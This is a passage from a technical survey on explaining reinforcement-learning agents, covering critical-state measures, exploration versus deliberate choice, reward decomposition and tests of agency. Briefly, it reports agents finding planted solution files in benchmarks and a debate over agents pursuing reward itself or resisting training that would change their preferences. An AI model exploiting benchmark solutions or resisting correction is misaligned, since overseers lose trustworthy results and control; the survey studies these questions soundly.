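while randomising at least a set share of the actions, since otherwise it could succeed by never interfering. The importance of a state is the mask's probability of leaving the agent alone there. In Pong, for example, the mask can safely randomise the paddle while the ball travels towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

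The method needs only the agent's observations and actions, not its value estimates. Cheng and colleagues report that it identified critical steps more accurately than earlier methods across ten tasks, from CartPole to StarCraft II and Connect 4. Once trained, the mask scores a new state immediately.

The absolute value in the objective makes training awkward, because the mask may swing between gaining and losing too much reward. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, removes the absolute value by assuming that random actions do no better than the policy, on average, in any state. The mask then only has to maximise the return plus a bonus α for each randomised step. This setup closely resembles a lazy-MDP with a random default, except that the mask can hand control only to the existing policy, so it describes the agent as it is, whereas a lazy agent learns new behaviour.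 The simpler version trained faster than the original and was about as accurate.

But its assumption fails for the agents that need repair. For the agent stuck in R1, a random action raises the return, so the simpler mask randomises R1 and marks it as unimportant. The original objective penalises a gain in return as much as a loss, so it favours a mask that does not randomise R1 and therefore marks it as critical.

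Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only recorded videos and their returns, without access to the actions. Their Deep State Identifier has one network that predicts a run's return from its frames and another that gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the second network to highlight a small number of frames that are enough to predict the return, while the remaining frames predict it badly.

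In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, the weights matched human labels of the critical states with an F1 score of 80% (a combined measure of missed states and false alarms). The frames around opening an ordinary door got an average weight of 0.81 if the agent had the key and 0.67 if it didn't, so the network had learned to give the same event more weight after an earlier success.

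Hiding frames from a predictor shows which frames help predict the outcome, but not whether a different action by the agent would have changed it. Once the ball has passed the paddle in Pong, the picture predicts a lost point perfectly, but the agent can no longer prevent it. Liu and colleagues' comparison of two grid-world policies has the same problem. One policy wrongly enters an extra room, and the highest weights fall on the frames inside the room, after it has decided to enter.

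Their second test does intervene, by perturbing a Pong agent's action in the 30 highest-scoring states. This cut the agent's win rate by 78 percentage points when they trained the identifier on one policy, and by 86 when they trained it on several. An earlier method, EDGE, cut it by 65 points. On agents it had never seen, however, the identifier trained on one policy did worse than chance, cutting the win rate by 31 to 40 points, compared with 50 to 63 for 30 random states. With several training policies, the drop was 77 to 85 points. This suggests that a critical state for one agent may be unimportant for another that plays the same game differently.

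### The worst small error

Replacing a robot's command with a random one often produces a movement that the robot would never make. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, ask instead how much damage a small error could do. Their measure, SCRIM, is

C(s) = max over δ of F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a)

where a is the expert's action in a recorded demonstration, δ is a disturbance within a fixed limit, and F is a learned score that rises as failure becomes more likely. To find the worst δ, they train an adversary that nudges the robot's actions and earns reward when the task fails. Breaking a task is usually easier to learn than improving it, because more actions cause failure than fix it.

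In a simulated hammering task, the score peaks just before the gripper closes on the handle, when a slight misalignment will make the robot drop the hammer. The measures from Huang and colleagues and from Karino and colleagues peak during contact instead. Both measures average over all possible actions, most of which are nothing like the errors the robot makes.

Ciftci and colleagues then trained new policies to imitate the demonstrations, giving more weight to states with high scores. The table shows the success rate over four simulated tasks, with 100 rollouts per task.

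| Weighting of the demonstrations | Average success, % |
|---|---|
| Equal | 48.5 |
| Best minus mean | 46.0 |
| Variance of Q | 49.2 |
| SCRIM | 61.5 |

The method didn't help in the peg-insertion task, where the policy was already fairly accurate in the critical states. On a real robot arm, success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76% after 50 rollouts to train the adversary, and success at hanging a roll of tape on a hook rose from 56% to 88% after 150. Each policy had only 25 test runs, so the standard error of each difference is about 12 or 13 points. The cube result alone is therefore weak evidence, but the tape result is fairly strong.

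The adversary disturbs every step during training, so F includes the effect of later disturbances. A high score therefore means that a small error now is dangerous for a robot that may make more errors later, which is a stricter test than replacing a single action. F is also a learned estimate, but it was trained on runs in which the disturbances actually took place.

### Unfamiliar states and combined effects

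A forced action can take the agent somewhere it has never been, where its policy may behave badly. The loss then reflects the agent's inexperience as well as the importance of the choice. Grushin and colleagues saw this in Pong. After a series of random actions, the APE-X agent sometimes lost a second point after it had regained control of its actions, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

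Whether that spoils the test depends on what the test is for. Someone responsible for the agent's safety wants to know about a bad recovery, whatever its cause. A researcher studying the task can let a more competent policy finish the run, or force only actions to which the agent gives a reasonable probability. Pouget and colleagues point out that muted runs are also useful for showing how the policy behaves in unfamiliar places.

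Replacing one action at a time can also miss decisions that matter only in combination. Suppose a door opens when the agent presses either of two buttons, and the agent presses both. If either press is replaced, the door still opens, so both presses look unimportant, although the agent has to make at least one. If the door instead opens only when both buttons are pressed, and the agent presses neither, no single replacement opens it.

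Testing every pair of steps is rarely practical, since an episode of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs. Random muting catches some combinations because it sometimes removes both presses in the same run. StateMask also has to account for combinations, because it can randomise one press but not both. Which one it keeps may be arbitrary, so a low score doesn't prove that the decision was irrelevant.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) deals with combinations directly. It finds the fewest action changes along a recorded path that would raise the expected reward above a chosen threshold, even under the least favourable model of the environment that the uncertainty allows. The method adds a counter of the remaining changes to each state, then runs a cautious form of value iteration. For the door that needs both buttons, it would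 identify the two changes required.

### Which replacement to use

The ranking of states can depend on how the action is replaced. A car might have 100 possible steering commands, one of which sends it off a cliff while the rest are equally good. A random replacement loses 1% of the expected return, and the worst replacement loses all of it. A small change to the command is harmless unless the fatal command is close to the chosen one.

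Grushin and colleagues prefer to replace the agent's choice with random actions rather than its lowest-rated action, because the agent may be wrong about which action is worst. They also object to using the variance of the action values, and give an example with 21 actions. If the policy's choice is worth 100 and all the others −100, the variance is about 1,814. If the values are spread evenly from −100 to 100, the variance rises to about 3,667, even though departing from the policy loses much less value on average.

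The choice of default matters for muting as well. Pouget and colleagues reran their tests with a random action instead of a repeated one and describe the difference as small in most games, but it was large for some tasks. To recover 90% of the performance in CartPole, the policy had to act in 61% of the steps with random actions as the default, compared with 22% with repeated actions. In Pong, the figures were 96% and 42%. Repeating the last action is often reasonable in both tasks, unlike taking a random one.

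The right replacement depends on the question. Random actions suit questions about glitches. A trained adversary suits questions about attacks or, if tightly limited, about imprecise motors. Actions that the agent's own policy sometimes takes suit questions about what else the agent might have done. A score is therefore incomplete unless its replacement rule is reported with it, just as a lazy-gap is incomplete without its default.

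### Environments without a save point

All the exact versions of the test require returning to the same state. If the software can't save a state but the environment is deterministic, the analyst can start again and repeat every recorded action up to the chosen step, as Grushin and colleagues recommend. ReplayRCA works this way and checks that every observation matches the recording exactly before it changes anything. Grushin and colleagues' procedure does not apply when the environment is random and its state can't be saved.

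Hospitals and roads fall into that category. One option is to measure in a simulator and take only the calibrated proxy into the real world, but Grushin and colleagues leave open how well safety margins carry over. In their robot experiments, Ciftci and colleagues instead ran the task repeatedly with disturbances, without rewinding, and let a network generalise from state to state. This is feasible when a failure means a dropped cube, but much less so when it could injure a patient.

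A learned model of the environment could also supply the missing runs. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a model that plays out several candidate action sequences from the same moment. It feeds its own predictions back in at each step, because there are no observations of paths the agent didn't take. The paper uses these imagined runs to train the model to keep the effects of different actions distinct, not to rank decisions. An analyst who used them for ranking would again depend on a network's estimates, and errors in early predictions would carry over into later ones.

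## Was the action a decision or exploration?

Suppose a log of the junction task shows that the agent turned left at J and lost about half of the available return. The agent may have learned the wrong action values, or a random number generator may have picked the turn so that the agent could learn what happens there, and the log would look the same in both cases. Wrong values are a fault in the policy, but a random turn is not evidence of which action the policy ranks highest.

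### Behaviour policy and target policy

An agent that always takes the action it rates highest may never discover that its ratings are wrong, so designers make it try other actions during training. The behaviour policy, which chooses the agent's actions, can then differ from the target policy, which the agent is learning about. The target policy is often the greedy policy without noise. The two policies are the same if the agent learns the value of its own noisy behaviour.

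An analyst usually wants to explain the policy that will run after training. Whether randomness in a log belongs to that policy depends on its source:

| Source | Example | Part of the policy under study? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added for training | The program replaces a tenth of the actions with random draws | No, if the designer switches it off afterwards |
| Entropy bonus | A maximum-entropy agent stays in C2 about a third of the time | Yes, if the agent still samples its actions in use |
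| Mixed strategy in a game | A poker agent bluffs with a certain probability | Yes, because opponents could exploit a predictable player |
| States that look alike | A robot gets the same picture in two places that need different actions | Yes, if acting at random is the best it can do |
| Ties | The agent picks between *left* and *right* in C1 by coin toss | Yes, but the choice doesn't affect the return |
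| Incomplete learning | A half-trained agent is still divided between *left* and *right* at J | Yes for this version of the agent, perhaps not for a later one |

Decisions and exploration are easiest to confuse when states look alike to the agent. In a standard example, a corridor has three cells and then a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. The middle cell reverses the controls, so *right* moves the agent left. The agent can't tell the cells apart and has no memory. If it always chooses *right*, it moves back and forth between the first two cells forever, and if it always chooses *left*, it never leaves the first. Its best policy is to choose *right* with a probability of about 0.59, which gets it to the goal in 11.6 steps on average. The agent has learned this probability, even though no single action reflects a preference.

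### Which actions came from the random branch?

The simplest training noise is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the greedy action, and otherwise it draws one of all the available actions with equal probability. The random draw can also land on the greedy action. With three actions and ε = 0.1,

P(greedy action) = 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933

P(each other action) = 0.1/3 = 0.033

In 3,000 steps, about 2,700 actions come from the greedy branch and 300 from the random one. About 200 of the random draws are non-greedy, and the other 100 match the greedy action. Every non-greedy action is exploratory. About 100 of the 2,800 greedy actions, or 3.6%, come from the random branch. If the agent rates *right* highest at J, a left turn there is certainly exploratory.

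This sorting requires the agent's estimates at the time of the action, since the greedy action may change during training. It also requires the value of ε at that time, which Karino and colleagues lowered from 0.905 to 0.005 while training their standard agent in the cliff maze. With four actions in that maze, about 70% of the greedy actions came from the random branch at the start, and only about 0.1% at the end. The sorting also depends on how the program breaks ties. If it always chooses *right* when there is a tie in C1, a left turn there is exploratory even though it is just as good.

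A softmax policy doesn't allow this kind of sorting, because the agent chooses each action in a single draw from one distribution. At α = 1, the softmax agent at J goes right 68% of the time, stays 30% and goes left 1%. The same probabilities describe an agent that goes right 38% of the time, tosses a coin between *right* and *stay* 61% of the time, and goes left 1% of the time. Almost half of the right turns come from a coin toss under the second description and none do under the first, but nothing in the agent makes either description truer. For a single action, an analyst can report only its probability and how much worse it was than the best alternative.

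The log of actions doesn't show which mechanism produced it, either. If the best action at J were valued 3.33α above two equal alternatives, a softmax agent would choose the three actions with the same probabilities as the epsilon-greedy agent above.

An analyst who can't rerun the agent can try to correct for the noise afterwards. Importance sampling weights each recorded run by the product, over its steps, of π(a|s)/b(a|s), where π is the target policy and b is the behaviour policy. This works only if b gives some probability to every action that π might take. It also wastes a lot of data. If π is the greedy policy, any run with a non-greedy action gets a weight of zero. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, only about 3% of 50-step runs get a nonzero weight.

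### Noise that shapes the final policy

Training noise can affect a policy even after the designer switches the noise off. The classic demonstration is a grid with a cliff along its bottom edge. The agent starts at one end of the cliff and must reach a goal at the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. During training the agent is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1.

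Two standard algorithms learn different routes here. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, both move their estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, random or not, so Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) estimates the value of the agent's behaviour, including its random actions. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will follow, so its target policy is the greedy one.

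Q-learning learns the shortest route, right along the edge of the cliff. While a tenth of the agent's actions are random, it goes over the cliff on one step in 40 along the edge, because a quarter of random actions lead downwards. In the usual layout, with ten cells above the cliff, it falls in more than a fifth of crossings. Sarsa learns a longer route, further from the edge, and collects more reward during training.

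Once the noise is off, the order reverses. The Q-learning agent walks safely along the edge, while the Sarsa agent still makes its detour. Someone who sees only the noiseless agent will look in vain for the danger it is avoiding, because the danger was its own random actions. The detour is nonetheless part of the final policy, and the agent makes it every time. (If the designer lowers ε gradually while training continues, both algorithms end up with the shortest route.)

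### When trying something is the decision

Exploration can also be the best choice available, with no randomness in it at all. The usual model is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms. Suppose one arm pays 0.5 per pull, and the agent knows it. Another arm either pays 1 every time, with probability 0.4, or never pays anything. One pull is enough to find out which. With three pulls left, the expected totals are:

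- Known arm throughout: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5
- Unknown arm first: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.8

The unknown arm gives an average reward of only 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the known arm, so trying it lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.1. But the result lets the agent pick the better arm afterwards, which raises the expected reward of each remaining pull from 0.5 to 0.7. Over two remaining pulls, that gain totals 0.4, which outweighs the initial loss. On the last pull, the information has no value because no choices follow, so the known arm is better.

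An agent that plays this task perfectly always tries the unknown arm. Trying it is the greedy action if the action values account for what the agent will learn and how it will use that information. An analyst who compares only the average payoffs per pull, 0.4 and 0.5, would mistake the choice for an error or noise. Exploring helps only if the agent uses the result. An agent that tries the unknown arm and then returns to the known one whatever happens can expect a total payoff of only 1.4, less than if it had never explored.

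Exact calculations like this are rarely feasible in large tasks, so designers use simpler methods. A novelty bonus adds reward for visiting unfamiliar states, for example β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. An agent that is greedy for reward plus bonus makes detours because they score higher on its training objective, even though they do not score higher on the task itself. Some bonuses instead reward the agent for observations it fails to predict. These can trap it in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable.

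Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and takes the action that would be best if it were true. In the bandit example, the agent tries the unknown arm with probability 0.4 on each pull until it learns the arm's value. Its expected total reward is 1.63, below the best possible 1.8, because the method doesn't account for how many pulls are left. Each trial is random, but its probability depends on the agent's uncertainty. The agent stops trying the arm if it turns out to be worthless, whereas with a fixed ε it would keep going back.

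An agent can also learn to explore if it trains on many tasks with different answers and has access to its own past results. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulated laboratory for this. The agent gets 60 noisy measurements to search 160,000 candidates, most of which don't work. It can use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one, and it nominates one candidate at the end.

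Karim and Keon trained a small network on reward from this environment. On new landscapes of the same kind, it picked better candidates than random ordering and roughly matched a hand-written search rule. It had learned where to search, since 61% of its new candidates were one letter away from one of the three with the highest readings. Within that region, its choices were still largely random. Its entropy at the end of training was 5.31 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 200 options.

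Another version, trained partly on protein data, used 68% of its measurements for re-tests when given a protein it had not seen, and did no better than random ordering. After retraining with an entropy bonus five times as large, it used 3% for re-tests and clearly beat random ordering. Karim and Keon tried the larger bonus only after seeing the poor result, but the comparison shows that randomness during training can affect how the final policy behaves, much as it does in cliff walking.

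### What an analyst should record and rerun

Several checks help to tell noise, preference and deliberate exploration apart:

1. **Log the sampling branch.** At each step, the program should record whether the action came from the random branch, along with ε, the action probabilities and the agent's current estimates. This takes little effort during the run and is often impossible to reconstruct later.
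2. **Evaluate with and without noise.** If the left turns at J disappear at ε = 0, they were noise. Karino and colleagues trained with exploration but measured the return using greedy actions only. The noisy run matters as well, because noise can hide a fault. In the corridor with reversed controls, an agent that favours *right* eventually reaches the goal at ε = 0.1, in a little over 44 steps on average, but never does once the noise is off. For a policy that samples its actions in normal use, always taking the likeliest action amounts to testing a different policy.
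3. **Repeat from the same state.** The analyst restores the state and the agent's memory, then draws new random numbers. With three actions and ε = 0.1, a particular non-greedy action should recur about once in 30 repeats. If it comes up 15 times in 20, the policy favours it.
4. **Change what the agent stands to learn.** An agent may pick the unknown arm every time simply because it prefers that arm. If it is exploring deliberately, it should take the known arm when only one pull is left, and go back to it after the unknown arm has paid nothing.

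Psychologists use a version of the last check on people. In the Horizon Task, a player makes four instructed pulls on two slot machines, then either one free choice or six. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, analysed data from 1,392 players. When players had six free choices rather than one, they were more inclined to pick the machine they knew less about, which psychologists call directed exploration. Their first free choice was also harder to predict, which is called random exploration.

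The extra unpredictability might only reflect patterns that a simple statistical model misses. Luo and colleagues therefore trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the choices. When also given the player's identity, the networks correctly predicted 81.9% of choices in short games and 75.9% in long ones. This gap of six percentage points was almost the same as the gap for the simple model fitted to each player. This is good evidence that some of the variation is real randomness, though a better predictor could still reduce it. With an artificial agent, an analyst can answer the question more directly by restoring the agent's memory and repeating the choice, which nobody can do with a person.

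### Do language-model agents explore on purpose?

A language model's behaviour varies from run to run because the model samples its tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats temperature sampling as the most basic form of exploration in training, but notes that this sampling does not systematically encourage deeper exploration. At a high temperature, the model may just word the same plan differently.

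In bandit tasks, temperature has had little effect on strategy. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play 200 games of 100 pulls at each of four sampling settings. When both arms paid out a quarter of the time, the models at temperature 0 pulled the same arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. When one arm was clearly better, they found it and seldom checked the other again.

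Raising the temperature mostly didn't change these habits. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 at temperature 2, which chose the better arm 65% of the time instead of 98% and earned about a third less. Its choices varied more, but it didn't explore any better. The models had to answer with a single token, so the study doesn't show what they would do if they could reason first.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, did let models reason. They fitted each player's choices with the formula

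P(arm k) ∝ exp(β[Q_k + φS_k + ρI_k])

where Q_k is the estimated payoff of arm k, S_k is the uncertainty about it, and I_k is 1 if the player chose that arm last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random choices, and a positive φ means that the player seeks out uncertain arms. In a simple two-armed task, reasoning generally raised φ and made choices less random. OpenAI's o3-mini, with high reasoning effort, explored uncertain arms more than people did. In a task with four arms whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, models still fell well short of people in directed exploration, even with reasoning.

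These numbers describe behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the same formula to Thompson sampling, the fit indicated random exploration, even though the algorithm's randomness comes from its uncertainty.

Karim and Keon also tested newer models in their simulated laboratory, without tools and with only the history of results as memory. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests in the generated landscape, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. The hand-written search rule spent 24% and made a better final pick than any of them. (On one of the two protein datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol scored above the rule, but the lead was uncertain.)

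Sampling noise can't explain such large differences. Running the three models that re-tested heavily at a temperature of 1.0 changed their re-testing by 0.3, 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points. Much of the re-testing wasn't deliberate information-seeking, because these models still used half to nearly all of their measurements for re-tests when every reading was exact and a repeat could add no information. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing, which suggests that they had run short of new candidates to try. In a separate test on two models, reasoning led them to try more candidates, but their final picks got worse.

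*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other interactive tasks, where simple explore-then-exploit programs consistently beat the models. In one search task, models often settled on a local peak early and used most of their remaining budget searching around it.

Adding randomness at the right point may improve exploration. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) has a model write down a strategy at high temperature and then carry it out at the normal one. On 144 coding problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 256 attempts, this worked better than using either temperature throughout. The strategy steers everything that follows, much like a forking token. Giving the model an explicit exploration algorithm may also help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites earlier work in which an algorithm related to Thompson sampling,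 carried out inside a language model, explored much better than prompting alone. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) finds that explicitly training models to explore improves their task performance.

Finding information is of little use unless the agent acts on it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this by hiding complete solutions in the environments of several agents. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that returns the solution in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

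Engländer and colleagues attribute agents' failure to use solutions they find to a lack of curiosity. But an agent might also leave a file marked as the solution alone because using it looks like cheating, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Some of their other results fit habit better than concern about cheating. Giving agents a file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had found, and more reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate in Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46%.

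An agent that ignores a discovery may still have registered it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models in grid worlds described in text. They estimated beliefs from the models' reports and internal representations, and found that the models often held information about the task more reliably than they acted on it.

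## Is the agent choosing an outcome or repeating what was rewarded?

Suppose an analyst has ruled out exploration, and the agent in the junction task still turns right at J every time. The turn may depend on the prize at the end of the road, so that the agent would go elsewhere if the prize moved. Or the network may simply output *right* whenever it sees J, because right turns there earned high returns in training. People call both kinds of behaviour "reward-driven", a phrase with at least three meanings:

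- The agent takes an immediate reward instead of a larger one that comes later.
- The agent acts for one component of the reward, such as speed, at the expense of another, such as safety.
- The agent repeats behaviour that reward reinforced in training, whether or not it still brings any reward.

An agent that always goes right at J passes up an immediate reward, so it isn't short-sighted, but it may still be repeating a reinforced movement.

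### Reward now and reward later

The table splits each action's value at J into the two terms of the Bellman equation, under two discount factors.

| Action at J | Reward now | Reward later, γ = 0.9 | Total | Reward later, γ = 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Stay | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

As before, the best action changes to *left* when γ falls below about 0.63. For an agent trained at γ = 0.6, turning left is optimal under the discount the designer chose, even though the agent looks impulsive.

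An analyst who doesn't know the discount γ can estimate it by retraining the agent with longer roads on the right and finding the length at which it stops going right. If the prize comes k steps after the turn, going right is worth 10γ^k, which stays above 4 up to k = 8 at γ = 0.9 and up to k = 91 at γ = 0.99.

An action is short-sighted if it gives a larger immediate reward than some alternative but a smaller total reward, before discounting. Turning left at J is short-sighted because it yields 4 in total, while the alternative yields 10. Leaving R2 gives a large immediate reward of 10 and nothing later, but it isn't short-sighted, because no other action there would yield more.

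*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the expected reward further, by future step. For a right turn at J, the expected rewards are 0, 0 and then 10. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) does something similar, and notes that splitting reward by type can compare the reward expected from coins with that from treasure chests but doesn't show when the agent expects to collect either.

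### Which part of the reward?

Splitting by type is the older idea. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, start from ordinary computer programs. Where programmers are unsure of the right logic, they insert a "choice point", and reinforcement learning works out what to do there. In one example, the program picks a direction of movement, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for each kind of fruit and a cost for lightning. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each of these. (The decision points need no detecting here, since the programmer wrote them in.)

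Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the separate values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The total reward is a sum over types c, and so is the action value:

Q(s, a) = Σ over c of Q_c(s, a)

Subtracting one action's values from another's, type by type, gives the reward difference explanation. Suppose the agent at J is a delivery robot whose reward has four parts, with these action values:

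| Reward type | Left | Right | Right − left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 3.0 | 9.0 | +6.0 |
| Battery charged | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Time spent | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Wear on the wheels | −0.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 8.1 | +4.1 |

With many reward types, such a list becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore add the minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of going right total 3.4, and the parcel's 6.0 alone outweighs them, so the explanation can leave out the battery.

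*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives figures from a trained agent playing Gopher, an Atari game about protecting a garden from a burrowing animal. Moving left had a value of 0.882 for the gopher component and 0.683 for the ground component. Moving left while pressing the fire button had values of 0.486 and 0.730. The agent moved left without firing, which was worth 0.396 more on the gopher component and 0.047 less on the ground component.

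All the components have to describe the same future behaviour. If an analyst computed the wear component for a robot that acted only to spare its wheels, that robot would stand still, and the four values would no longer add up to the value of anything the real robot does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes learning the components with a version of Sarsa, which avoids this problem because every component's target uses the action that the agent takes next. The paper shows the results as "reward bars", one per component for each action.

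Reward decomposition is now well established. Saulières counts 10 works that explain an agent by its expected rewards, many of them using decomposition, and 16 that use expected states. But the reward components are only as informative as the designer's labels. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. If a designer rewards both finding keys and opening chests, a large key component doesn't show whether the agent would still collect keys once there were no chests left to open.

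### What does reward do to a policy?

Most trained policies receive no reward signal when they run. Training uses the reward only to adjust the network, so the designer could delete the reward function afterwards without changing how the agent acts. The exceptions are agents that keep learning while in use, can see their score, or plan with a model of the reward.

A basic policy-gradient method shows how the adjustment works. After the agent takes action a in state s, the program changes the network's parameters θ by

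λ × A(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a|s)

where λ is a small learning rate, A is the estimated advantage of the action, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Take an agent that chooses between *left* and *right* at J by coin toss, so that the advantages are −2.05 and 2.05. If the policy is a softmax with one adjustable score per action and λ is 0.1, a single right turn raises the probability of *right* from 50% to 55%. A single left turn has exactly the same effect. It pays 4, but that is less than the agent averages from J, so training makes it rarer. Reinforcement doesn't just repeat whatever paid.

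The update also doesn't record why the action was rewarded. Turner (2022) builds on this in *Reward is not the optimization target* to argue that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce reward optimisers, defined as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot works out that the button changes its own network. That knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training never strengthened computations about the button. If the robot acts to keep floors clean, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press the button instead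 of cleaning.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Some theorems guarantee that an agent eventually learns an optimal policy, but Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents, which can't try every action in every situation.

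The replies mostly concern agents that understand their own training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that such an agent would score higher by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so over time training should favour policies that pursue reward. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might come to favour the task early on and then avoid experiences that would change that preference. Christiano thought this would work only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Others objected that Turner's point was less new, or the mistake less common, than the essay implied.

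*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question thread, reports a further objection from the writer Gwern, who considers reward the real target of a broad range of algorithms. An agent that searches through possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward is a clear case, at least while it searches. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that lack a model for predicting such futures, like the policy gradient above. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model that has already been trained on text about reward.

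Whether an agent comes to pursue reward therefore depends on the algorithm and on what the agent already knows, not on the definition of reward. The dispute hardly arises for the five-row lookup table in the junction task, because the table cannot represent reward.

### Changing what the action leads to

An analyst can tell whether an agent is pursuing an outcome or repeating a rewarded action by changing the action's consequences and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Psychologists test animals this way, for example by making a food unpleasant and seeing whether a rat still presses the lever that used to deliver it. Forced replacement changes the action without changing the environment.

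*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices for profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to them. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

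Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It aims left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands where it aimed with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Changing p or q changes the best choice:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it aims left | If it aims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
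| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In an ordinary causal graph of this task, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the rule that produces each variable. Here those rules are the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness p and the cheese's placement q. An arrow from one rule to another means that changing the first changes the second. If the mouse has time to learn about each change, it adapts to both p and q, so its way of choosing has an arrow from each.

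If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse lands, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if the response persists when the experimenter cuts the influencing variable off from its own effects, but disappears when the experimenter cuts the responding variable off from its effects. Of the two arrows, only the one from the cheese's placement is terminal.

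The full procedure has four steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one, and draw an arrow if the other changes. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Run the two cutting tests on each arrow between rules, and mark the terminal ones.
3. Label a variable as a decision if its rule receives a terminal arrow, and as a utility if its rule sends one.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

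A variable therefore counts as a decision if its mechanism would adapt to changes in how it affects some utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities, which no other agent may share. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and they must break ties consistently. Only decisions may adapt in this way, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

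Trained networks rarely respond optimally, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. The procedure can still find their decisions under weaker conditions, but it may also label other variables as decisions. When a person and a robot share a utility, which breaks the first assumption, the procedure merges them into one agent.

The procedure would label many steps as decision points. In the junction task, it labels the action in C1 as a decision as well as the action at J, because an adaptive agent would learn to avoid a pit if an experimenter dug one on the left of C1. The test separates actions that would change if their consequences changed from actions that wouldn't. Finding the steps where much depends on the action still requires one of the measures of stakes.

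### Can a frozen network pass?

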